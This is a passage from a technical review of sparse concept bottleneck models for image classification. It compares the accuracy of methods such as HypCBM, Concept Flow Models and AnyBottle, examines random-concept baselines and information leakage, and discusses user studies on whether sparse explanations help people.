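A general concept with a norm of 0.27 has a half-width of about 70°, and a more specific one with a norm of 0.50 has a half-width of about 30°. With η = 1.4, an image at 56° from the general concept's axis has an angle-to-half-width ratio of 0.8 and a score of 0.6. To score at least 0.6 for the specific concept, an image has to lie within 24° of that concept's axis. At 56° the ratio would be about 1.9, so the score would be exactly 0. Because η is above 1, an image slightly outside a cone still gets a positive score. Concepts with a norm below 0.27 would be active on nearly everything, and Uyterlinde and colleagues remove them.

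An elastic-net layer with α = 0.99 follows. These are the ImageNet accuracies at different concept budgets:

| Scores and backbone | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypCBM, HyCoCLIP | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Label-free, HyCoCLIP | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| Label-free, CLIP trained on the same 20 million images | 7.7% | 15.3% | 30.7% | 47.3% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
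| Label-free, OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million images | 17.4% | 34.0% | 51.8% | 52.6% | 54.0% | 73.8% |

With 10 concepts, HypCBM reaches 34.6%, more than double either baseline trained on the same data. On the same backbone, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 points when the number of concepts is unlimited. The cones therefore add almost nothing when all the scores are used together, but they make a small set of scores much more useful, which reduces the accuracy lost to sparsity.

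The baselines are suspiciously weak, though. Uyterlinde and colleagues report 17.4% for the label-free model on ImageNet at a budget of five, while Srivastava and colleagues measured 52.88% with five weights per class, also using OpenAI's CLIP. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the budget as a number of active concepts, which could be a stricter limit than weights per class, and the fitting may differ too. The doubling holds within their setup, but it is unclear how much of it would remain against a baseline as strong as Srivastava and colleagues'.

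Exact zeros alone don't explain the gain. When Uyterlinde and colleagues matched HypCBM's sparsity on CIFAR-100 by keeping only the highest label-free scores, accuracy at a budget of five fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. The choice of hyperbolic model also matters. On the scene dataset SUN397 with 50 concepts, HypCBM reached 69.9% with HyCoCLIP but 51.1% with MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model whose training didn't explicitly order the concepts from general to specific.

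The extra structure thus comes from HyCoCLIP's pretraining. I think this is an advantage of HypCBM, because no part of the model before the final layer trains on the classes, which leaves fewer places where class information could be hidden. HypCBM does poorly when a hierarchy of words doesn't help. On CUB, with human-written attributes as concepts, it reached 13.5% at a budget of five and never more than 45.3%. Bird species differ in details such as wing color, which don't fit well into a hierarchy.

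### A tree of small decisions

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) splits one decision among all classes into several smaller ones. The method averages CLIP's image vectors for each class, clusters the averages into a tree, and prunes the tree until four branching points remain. A lasso selects separate concepts for each branching point from GPT-generated candidates. An image of a cat might first go to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to "domesticated", and finally to "cat".

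At each branching point, a small linear layer on the local concepts gives every branch a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, times a learned correction for that class. Concepts elsewhere in the tree don't affect the branch probabilities on that path, so the concept "side doors" can't count as evidence for the class "cat".

The next table gives accuracy, then NEC. Every result uses CLIP's ViT-B/32. LaBo and the tree have the same total number of concepts, which is 60 for CIFAR-10 and about two per class for the other datasets.

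| Dataset | Linear layer on CLIP's features | LaBo | Concept Flow Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.59% | 90.93% / 58 | 91.59% / 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.53% | 70.98% / 184 | 72.29% / 55 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 95.00% | 84.62% / 191 | 84.60% / 46 |
| CUB | 71.68% | 65.13% / 358 | 65.68% / 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 75.25% | 69.86% / 369 | 70.79% / 92 |

On CIFAR-100, the tree is 1.3 points more accurate than LaBo and uses less than a third as many concepts per class. But LaBo has no sparsity penalty, and an elastic net might have shortened its concept lists too.

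Wang and Paschke tested this on CIFAR-10 with the post-hoc model. They added an elastic net to both models and adjusted its strength until the counts matched.

| NEC | Post-hoc model | Concept Flow Model |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty (57 and 7) | 91.36% | 91.68% |
| 5 | 85.85% | 90.66% |
| 3 | 84.41% | 90.61% |

The tree loses about one point of accuracy where the flat layer loses six or seven. It also needs a much weaker penalty, since it starts with only seven concepts per class. A second test used random phrases as concepts. The penalty affected both models similarly when each branching point in the tree had as many concepts as the whole flat layer, but the tree lost accuracy sooner when the two models had the same total number of concepts. The number of concepts available for each decision evidently matters more than the total.

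The matched comparison covers one dataset with ten classes, and its counts are puzzling. The tree's 60 concepts over four branching points average 15 per point, and most classes pass through more than one point, yet the published NEC is 6.9. If concepts were counted differently for the tree and the flat layer, the two models weren't matched.

Some of the complexity has clearly moved into the tree, since grouping the classes at random lowered accuracy from 71.24% to 60.35% on TinyImageNet, though only from 92.26% to 90.82% on CIFAR-10. The branching itself barely lowers accuracy. When Wang and Paschke gave each branching point CLIP's full image vector instead of concept scores, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.67%, almost the same as for an ordinary linear layer. The remaining loss comes from having few concepts at each point.

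In return, a reader can see where a decision went wrong. For example, when the model misclassified a parking meter as a reel, its path had a first step at 100%, a doubtful second step at 69% and a third at 99%. But the concepts are no more reliable than in a flat model. For a photograph of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", the strongest concepts at the first step included "child-sized cleaning tool".

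### A budget for the whole model

All of these methods except Take 5 leave the total number of concepts fairly large. *AnyBottle* limits that total directly. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 8,192 unnamed concepts and a teacher, which is a small neural network that classifies images from the same backbone's features. It then adds one concept at a time:

1. Find the images on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst.
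2. Find the regions of those images that matter to the teacher but not to the current concepts.
3. Among concepts active in those regions, add the one that best explains the remaining error.
4. Retrain the linear layer and repeat until it matches the teacher or stops improving.

The results below are differences from the teacher in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts in the whole model | Difference from the teacher, points |
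|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

Choosing concepts at random raised the average number used from 145 to 231 and widened the average gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The number of classes is a poor guide to how many concepts a task needs. Classifying seven kinds of skin lesion takes 447 concepts, more than classifying 102 kinds of flower does. The teacher is weak on the lesions, and the lesion classes are very uneven in size.

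These totals aren't comparable with five weights per class, since a flower's score may depend on all 166 concepts. To shorten individual explanations, the final training round randomly cuts off the end of the concept list, which trains the layer to work with only the first few. The model can then stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a gorilla and three on a boxer, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

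Having few concepts in total helps most with naming them. An automated agent can test a concept by editing images and measuring how the score changes, which is practical for 34 concepts but not for 8,192, and a person can check the results. However, the selection keeps whatever reproduces the teacher's behavior, including any shortcut the teacher has learned.

Part of the accuracy also comes from adapting the dictionary to the teacher before selection starts. Without that step, the gap on ISIC-7 was 12.4 points instead of 2.2, and the model needed 404 concepts instead of 166 on Flowers-102. As with Take 5, the model needs fewer concepts partly because training has changed them.

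## Random concepts and information leakage

High accuracy with few weights doesn't show that concepts match their names. Concepts with nonsense names, or with no training, can also support accurate predictions. Limiting the number of weights lowers the accuracy of those predictions a lot on some datasets and surprisingly little on others.

### Nonsense phrases as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, the paper that introduced LM4CV, replaced GPT-3's concepts with random phrases of one to five English words. They scored each image on the phrases with a version of CLIP that has 512 image features, then trained a dense final layer on the scores.

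| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 concepts | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Car models | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

With four concepts, the GPT-3 names give clearly higher accuracy than random phrases. With 512, the difference is less than a point on every dataset except CUB, where it is just under three. On CUB, halving the number of random phrases to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply at 64.

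Yan and colleagues also tried phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", made of one to three random colors and the word "wings". These describe something a bird can have, and in small numbers they did better than random, nonsensical phrases, but in large numbers they did worse. Their text vectors all point in similar directions, so hundreds of them measure much the same thing. The vectors of random phrases are probably close to perpendicular, and 512 perpendicular vectors are enough to recover all 512 image features from the scores.

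### Why enough random concepts always work

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this for a random concept layer, which is an untrained layer with weights drawn from a normal distribution. Its "concepts" have no names. Suppose the backbone has d features and the layer has k random concepts. Take any linear classifier on the features, with weights w for a class. Theorem 4.1 states that a linear classifier on the random scores can approximate that class score with an expected squared error of at most

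λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 if k is d or more.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The theorem assumes that the features have some variance in every direction.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Each random score is a weighted sum of features, so a weighted sum of random scores is one too. Its feature weights are a combination of the k random weight vectors.
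2. The bias can cancel any average difference between the two classifiers. The error that remains is at most λ_max times the squared distance between w and the closest such combination.
3. When k is less than d, the random vectors span k of the d dimensions, with no preferred orientation. On average, a share of k/d of the squared length of w falls inside that span, and the rest, 1 − k/d, is lost.
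4. When k is at least d, the vectors span the whole space with probability 1, so some combination equals w exactly.

An example with two features shows how the last step works. Suppose the class score is 1.4z₁ + 0.7z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the features. Random concept A computes z₁ + 2z₂, and random concept B computes 3z₁ − z₂. Neither concept means anything, but 0.5A + 0.3B equals the class score exactly.

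The ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 1,024 features, which gives these bounds:

| Random concepts (k) | 1 − k/d | Largest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.875 | 87.5% of λ_max × ‖w‖² |
| 512 | 0.5 | 50% of λ_max × ‖w‖² |
| 1,024 | 0 | none |

The error equals the bound only if the features vary equally in all directions. Real features vary mostly in fewer directions, so fewer random concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) show that if the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts can reproduce the original classifier exactly. For example, if CLIP's features filled only 100 of their 1,024 dimensions, 100 random concepts would be enough. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, trained concept models were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

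Errors in the class scores also need not reduce accuracy, because a prediction changes only when a different class gets the highest score. At k = 512, a model could have a sizable squared error and still classify most images correctly.

### Five weights from a large random pool

The theorem concerns the number of concepts available to a dense layer, which can give all of them a weight. A sparse layer with five weights per class can't combine 1,024 scores to rebuild a class score, but training can still select from all 1,024 the five that happen to suit each class best.

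If the features vary equally in all directions, five random concepts capture about 0.5% of the squared length of w on average, and the best five out of 1,024 capture about 5% by a rough calculation. The best five should capture more with real features, which vary mostly in fewer directions.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how accurate such layers are in practice. The last column repeats the label-free model's accuracy for comparison.

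| Dataset and backbone | Features | Random concepts | Random, 5 weights | Random, average of 5 to 30 | Label-free, 5 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 67.55% | 77.45% | 84.05% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 29.52% | 47.21% | 56.52% |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 512 | 25.37% | 40.13% | 31.35% |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 18.04% | 39.63% | 52.88% |
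| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 41.49% | 61.97% | 60.30% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 512 | 512 | 68.91% | 73.44% | 53.51% |

On Places365, the random layer reached 17.57% with five weights per class and averaged 28.62%.

All these figures are far above chance, which is 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10. The random layer also beats LM4CV at five weights per class on all four datasets with the CLIP backbone. Choosing five concepts separately for each class from a meaningless pool evidently gives higher accuracy than using LM4CV's five meaningful concepts for the whole model.

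The label-free model's 84.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74 points higher than guessing but only 16.5 points higher than using random concepts. On ImageNet with the ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy is 19 points higher than the random layer's at five weights per class, and 6 points higher on average over the six sparsity levels. The average is therefore the weaker test of whether the model's concepts are better than random ones.

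### Random concepts that beat named ones

On CUB with the ResNet-18, random concepts are 15.4 points more accurate than label-free concepts at five weights per class. Their average accuracy is also higher, at 73.44% against 69.11%. VLG-CBM is only 6.9 points more accurate than random concepts at five weights per class.

The likely reason is the backbone, which was trained on these 200 species. Photographs of one species therefore have similar features and get fairly similar scores on any random mixture of those features. With 512 random concepts and roughly bell-shaped scores, a typical species lies more than three standard deviations from the average on at least one concept. The sparse layer needs only the few concepts on which a species stands out. With CLIP's features, the random layer's accuracy drops to 25.37%, although that layer also has only half as many concepts as features.

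Label-free concepts are less suited to this kind of search because there are only 211 of them and many describe plumage that dozens of species share. A dense layer on the same scores still reaches 74.25% accuracy, so a lack of information is not the main problem.

Correctly named concepts can give lower accuracy than random ones at a fixed count, so this result doesn't show that the label-free names are wrong. A perfect detector of yellow heads would respond to several species, so it couldn't identify any one of them by itself. A random mixture of features doesn't have to match a name and can separate species in any way that happens to work.

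### The case for a low count as a control on leakage

Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their theorem that limiting the number of weights should prevent a model from rebuilding the backbone's features from a large number of unrelated scores. The limit should reduce accuracy less with meaningful concepts, because a few of them can identify an object. They regard the low accuracy of random concepts at five weights as a sign that leakage is under control.

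The results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet support them. But on CUB with the ResNet-18, the random layer with five weights per class is only 4.5 points below its own average, so the limit controls very little there.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights also doesn't limit the information in a single concept score. For example, a model could have 200 concepts named after bird parts, each of which actually detects one species. It would need only one weight per class for full accuracy, so it would be extremely sparse, but all of its explanations would be false.

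*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two measures that distinguish these possibilities. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the class than its true value does, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do, averaged over pairs. Removing weights from the final layer doesn't change either measure, because both are computed from the concept scores. Both also require true concept labels, which most of the sparse models here don't have. A low value doesn't always indicate a better model. One of the models tested had almost no leakage by these measures because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

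*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test in which shuffling breaks the link between images and concept labels. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The label-free model leaked strongly, and the paper attributes this to the model's continuous scores. A score of 0.21 instead of 0.20 can help identify a class even if both values mean the concept is absent.

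*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an older remedy, which is to convert each score to yes or no before the final layer receives it. This removes the fine differences between scores, but a species detector with the wrong name would still work, because it needs only one bit to indicate whether a bird is a Bobolink.

### The "bird pizza" test

De Santis and colleagues argue that VLG-CBM's labels produce this kind of detector, because its object detector looks for a concept only in photographs of the classes that GPT-3 listed it for.

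To test this, they replaced every CUB concept with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find the phrase in at least some photographs. They left the number of concepts, the assignment of concepts to species, and VLG-CBM's original code unchanged.

With random words as concepts, the model identified birds with accuracy close to the original network's 76.67% when, on average, only about 1.5 of these meaningless concepts made up 95% of a class score. VLG-CBM's high accuracy at five weights per class is therefore no evidence that its real concept names are accurate.

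De Santis and colleagues then had the detector look for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy fell for both real concepts and random words, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. Real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random words when explanations were short. The difference was clearer for the team's own model, M-CBM, when three to five concepts covered 95% of a class score. When it took ten or more, M-CBM was about equally accurate with real concepts and random words.

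The M-CBM result is the better evidence for a low count. When the labels don't depend on the class, only a short list can distinguish meaningful concepts from random words. But random words did much better than guessing at every count, and De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the count reduces leakage without eliminating it.

The test doesn't show that VLG-CBM's real labels are bad. Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with human ones on CUB and found that about 72% of its positive labels were correct and that it detected about 97% of the concepts that were present. But these figures describe only the training labels, and a concept layer trained on those labels could still rely on whatever identifies the species.

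### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to what they call the linearity problem in the design of models such as the label-free one. The concept layer and the final layer each multiply their input by a matrix, and the two matrices combine into one, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the features, regardless of the concepts' names.

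In one example using 100 of ImageNet's classes, a linear model reached over 85% accuracy with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and did equally well with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

CBM-Suite replaces the linear concept layer with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the layers no longer reduce to one matrix. The final layer stays linear, so the concepts' contributions still add up to the class score. The paper's abstract places the nonlinear layer after the concept scores, but its method section puts it inside the part that computes them.

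Replacing the relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy on the 100 classes by roughly 25 points but barely changed the linear model's accuracy. The choice of concepts therefore matters more in the nonlinear model. But that model still reached around 60% accuracy with irrelevant concepts, compared with 1% for guessing, so much of the leakage remains.

The ReLU also costs accuracy:

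| Concept layer | Ordinary training | Trained to imitate a classifier on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The second column shows results with distillation, in which the final layer learns to copy the outputs of a linear classifier trained directly on the features. This recovers over half of the lost accuracy. Since that classifier doesn't use concepts, copying it could lead the final layer to find class information that the concept names don't cover. Tapli and colleagues say this needs further study.

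The linearity argument is weaker for very sparse layers. The two matrices still combine into one, but with five weights per class, each class's feature weights must be a combination of the weights of only five concepts. Five of the theorem's 1,024 random concepts can't reproduce every classifier, although the full set can. Tapli and colleagues use an elastic net but don't compare models at a fixed number of weights per class, so their experiments don't show how much of the problem would remain with five weights per class.

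Not every nonlinear step helps prevent information leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible classifier can reverse a function that loses no information, such as tanh, and recover the features behind random scores. This result doesn't apply directly to CBM-Suite, which has a linear final layer and a ReLU that discards negative values.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a concept list before any training. For each image, they take the 100 highest standardized scores, convert them to shares that sum to 1, and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. With SAIL, another image-text model, the entropy on the 100 ImageNet classes was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law terms. With CLIP, the difference nearly vanished (4.479 and 4.480), and on CUB the Roman law terms scored better than the human-written bird attributes.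 The check is unreliable with CLIP, the model that most of this research uses.

### Testing the scores without the final layer's help

A trained final layer can hide bad concept scores because it learns whatever weights best predict the class from them. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for this with a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, where the color, texture and shape of every object are known. For each model, they compared the trained final layer with a fixed one that applies the correct rule. The fixed layer identifies a "red striped square" by its scores for "red", "striped" and "square", so it fails if those scores don't measure the concepts they are named after.

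| Source of the concept labels | Trained final layer | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly changed | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarity, as in the label-free model | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 similarity | 100% | 78% |
| Object detector, as in VLG-CBM | 100% | 4% |

With 36 classes, random guessing gives about 3% accuracy. The trained layers look equally good, although the concept scores they use range from nearly perfect to almost useless as inputs to the correct rule.

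This test is hard for VLG-CBM because its object detector learned from natural photographs and often failed to find colored shapes on a white background, so the 4% probably doesn't apply to birds. The closest equivalent for real photographs is the comparison of active concepts with human annotations described earlier, in which CLIP-based scores also did poorly.

The first row shows that labels don't have to be perfect. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that random errors tend to cancel out during training if they are unrelated to the backbone's features. Consistent errors, such as marking "boat" whenever an image contains water, don't cancel out. The concept layer then learns to detect water under the name "boat", and a sparse final layer can use "boat" as one of the five concepts from which it predicts a harbor.

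## Whether people understand sparse layers better

Researchers accept the lower accuracy of a sparse layer because they expect people to understand it better. User studies have tested this in different ways, with different results. People predicted a model's choice much better with a sparse layer than with a dense one, but sparsity made almost no difference to which explanation they picked as more reasonable. Their trust in a model seems to have depended mainly on whether the listed concepts were in the photograph.

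### Whether a short list is faithful to the model

A list of five concepts is misleading if the decision mostly depends on other concepts. Wong and colleagues tested for this by keeping only a layer's largest weights for each class, ten for images and five for text, without refitting the layer. They also did the opposite, deleting those weights and keeping the rest. Earlier sections gave some of the results.

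| Task | Dense, all weights | Sparse, all weights | Dense, largest only | Sparse, largest only | Dense, rest only | Sparse, rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% | 55.22% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07% | 73.48% | 72.42% | 73.45% | 48.75% | 0.91% |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23% | 59.99% | 28.99% | 45.82% | 34.65% | 19.83% |
| Places-10, standard | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 81.20% | 10.00% |
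| Sentiment of sentences | 91.51% | 90.37% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 91.28% | 50.92% |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.53% | 67.57% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.14% | 50.00% |

On ImageNet with the standard network, keeping only the ten largest weights per class lowers the dense layer's accuracy by 15.6 points and the sparse layer's by 2.5. Without those weights (the "rest only" columns), the dense layer is right on 55% of images and the sparse layer on 11%. The sentiment task is the extreme case, because the dense layer is close to chance with only its five largest weights and loses almost no accuracy without them. Someone who reads only those five weights therefore learns very little about how the layer makes its predictions.

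Not every dense layer behaves like this. In the wider ImageNet network, keeping only the dense layer's ten largest weights gives 72.42% accuracy, about a point less than the whole sparse layer. On Places-10, keeping only the ten largest loses no accuracy, but keeping only the remaining weights loses little too, so a different list of features would have worked nearly as well.

Sparse layers can fail the test too. In three of the twelve comment detectors that Wong and colleagues tried, the sparse layer's accuracy fell to exactly 50.00% with five weights. Half of the test comments are toxic, so this suggests that the cut-down layer gave every comment the same label. Deleting weights without adjusting the bias can cause that even if the remaining features still separate the comments, so the test can make a short list of features look worse than it is.

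In the similar test by Srivastava and colleagues, cutting CUB models to five weights per class changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but between 49% and 98% of those of the label-free model, LaBo and LM4CV. VLG-CBM's figure is low mainly because its layer already averaged five weights per class, so the test could delete only the surplus in classes that had more. The other three models had no such limit. The label-free model would probably do well too if it were trained at five weights. Srivastava and colleagues show three of its explanations at that setting, and in all three the contributions outside the list round to 0.00. The limit makes the list complete but doesn't improve the reasons in it. For one bird, the two main reasons are still "NOT a brown and white color scheme" and "NOT a black bib with white stripes".

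When an explanation of a dense layer's prediction lists only the top concepts, the omitted concepts can together contribute more than the listed ones. In one LM4CV explanation, the largest contribution is +141 and the concepts outside the top five add up to −257. In one LaBo explanation, the top five concepts contribute about 0.02 each and all the others together contribute 41.25.

### Predicting the model's choice

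Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's behavior from its final layer, which researchers call simulating the model. They used a robust ResNet-50 with two final layers, one dense and one with about 39 features per class. The features had no names, so participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw synthetic images that strongly activate each feature. A task went like this:

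1. The researchers picked an ImageNet class but didn't tell the participant which one.
2. They drew five features at random from those with a substantial weight for the class (more than 5% of the largest), and showed them with their weights.
3. They showed three photographs. The model's score for the class put one in the top 0.01% of all test images, one in the top 1–2% and one in the top 5–10%.
4. The participant chose the photograph that best matched the features.

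With 100 classes, ten tasks per class and two layers, there were 2,000 tasks. Five people did each task, and their answers were combined by majority vote, weighted by confidence.

| Photograph with the highest score | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, and the margin of error is about 3 points for all tasks. In the last row, the model gave its highest score to a photograph of something else, and with the sparse layer people still picked that photograph more than half the time. They were following the model's reasoning and not just recognizing an object.

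This is the best evidence that sparsity helps people, since both layers use the same features. But people may have failed with the dense layer either because its features were harder to interpret or because they saw too few of them. Five features are a fair sample of 39, while the dense layer gives weight to all 2,048, and many of those could pass the 5% threshold. The task was also easier than most real decisions, because the three photographs had very different scores. The sparse layer in this study was 57.65% accurate, about 3.6 points below the dense one.

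In a related experiment, Wong and colleagues showed people photographs from two classes that share a feature and asked what the photographs had in common. People could identify the pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The researchers also showed people photographs that the sparse model had misclassified, along with the main feature behind each wrong prediction. People said this feature matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature, which suggests they could see what had caused the error. This second comparison did not include a dense layer.

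A sparse layer can also reveal faults in the dense model it replaces. By reading the sparse layer of a toxicity detector, Wong and colleagues noticed that words for identity groups counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases, and the dense model's in 62.2%. Developers could avoid the loss of accuracy by inspecting the sparse layer but keeping the dense one for predictions, as long as they check each finding on the dense model.

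### Preferring an explanation

People can prefer an explanation without being able to predict anything from it. Oikarinen and colleagues measured preference by showing Mechanical Turk workers two explanations of the same correct ImageNet prediction and asking which was more reasonable. They compared the label-free model with three others on 350 images. Three raters judged each comparison, for a total of 3,150 judgments.

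Workers favored the label-free model's explanations over those of a standard ResNet-50 with a dense layer in 64.2% of ratings, and over those of the same network with a sparse layer in 65.2%. After the researchers removed workers who had contradicted themselves, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. Making the standard network's layer sparse didn't improve its ratings.

The third comparison was between the label-free model and a dense version of itself, and sparsity again had little effect. Oikarinen and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suspect the format was the cause, because it showed workers only the names of the top five concepts, without their contributions. The top five are often similar in a dense and a sparse layer, but they make up a few percent of the dense model's decision and often 60–70% of the sparse model's, which the workers couldn't see. The format also left out negative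 reasons, which people might have found less convincing.

We can therefore learn little from this result about whether sparsity helps people understand a model. It does show that people can't tell from a list of names how much of the decision the list leaves out. Anyone who shows users a top-five list should probably print the sum of the other contributions next to it.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study with 200 images per comparison and three raters each. Ratings ran from 1, if the other model's explanation was strongly more reasonable, to 5, if VLG-CBM's was, with 3 meaning the two were equal. VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV. The published scores of 2.67 and 2.62 for the other models are the same ratings counted from the opposite end of the scale.

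With 600 ratings, an average of 3.33 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a third of a step above a tie. The standard deviation was 1.54, compared with about 1.41 if people had chosen among the five answers at random, so many raters must have had strong opinions in opposite directions. The models also differ in their concepts and in how they learned them, so even a large preference couldn't be attributed to sparsity.

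### Trusting the model

Panousis and Marcos showed 30 bird photographs to each of 50 people, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each one contributed to its prediction. Participants rated whether the prediction was right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to +2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers averaged the ratings for each model to get a trust score, then compared it with Clarity, their joint score for accuracy, precision and sparsity.

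| Property of the model | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision (share of active concepts that are present) | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity (share of concepts switched off) | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

These correlations rest on only eight models. The study used 100 photographs and 800 photograph-explanation pairs, or eight explanations per photograph, and the p-values are consistent with a sample of eight. The 1,500 individual ratings make each model's trust score more precise but don't increase the number of models. The 95% confidence interval for the sparsity correlation, by a standard approximation, runs from about −0.13 to 0.92, so sparsity could matter a lot for trust or not at all.

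Panousis and Marcos then predicted trust from Clarity and sparsity together. The standardized coefficients were 0.97 for Clarity and 0.001 for sparsity (p = 0.99). Because sparsity is already one of the three parts of Clarity, its coefficient shows only that it adds nothing beyond its contribution to Clarity. Stronger evidence against sparsity is that a version of Clarity without it correlated with trust about equally well. Precision probably accounts for most of Clarity's correlation with trust, since accuracy's own correlation was negative.

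Much of the correlation across the eight models could come from a single difference between two kinds of concept score. Models that used the trained attribute predictor had an average trust of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56, while those that used CLIP's scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25.

Panousis and Marcos report how confident people were that the model was right, but not how often people judged this correctly. A participant who saw wrong concepts might well have distrusted a correct prediction. If sparse explanations are supposed to help people catch a model's errors, the useful figure would be how much lower people's confidence ratings were for wrong predictions than for right ones.

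### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of explanations shown to 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth got example images instead. The model classified scenes, and the task was limited to four possible classes.

Participants in the concept groups marked each concept as present or absent in a photograph, and the interface used their answers to compute a score for each class. The last column of the table shows how often the highest-scoring class was the one the model had chosen. For the group with example images, it shows how often people guessed the model's chosen class.

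| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognized | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per class | 11.6 s | not tested | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time in total but less per concept (2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32), and they missed more of what was in the picture. Their predictions didn't get worse, perhaps because mistakes on single concepts partly cancel out in a longer sum. Their predictions also weren't clearly better than those people made with example images. Individual results varied so much, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, that a five-point gap between groups of about 30 people could easily be due to chance.

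The participants then chose how many concepts they would prefer an explanation to use. They saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation of each length could reproduce, so they had to weigh simplicity against correctness. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for the shortest option, 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

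This supports a limit higher than five, because most people were willing to read more in return for a more correct explanation. The label-free model's 25 to 35 weights per class are near the upper end of what they accepted.

These numbers don't apply exactly to sparse final layers, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted concepts across the explanations of all four classes, and four classes with five weights each can involve up to 20 different concepts. Their explanations were also separate linear models fitted to imitate a trained classifier. Shortening such an explanation makes it less faithful but doesn't change the classifier's predictions, whereas removing weights from a concept bottleneck model's final layer does change the model's predictions. Most of the participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might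 accept longer lists.

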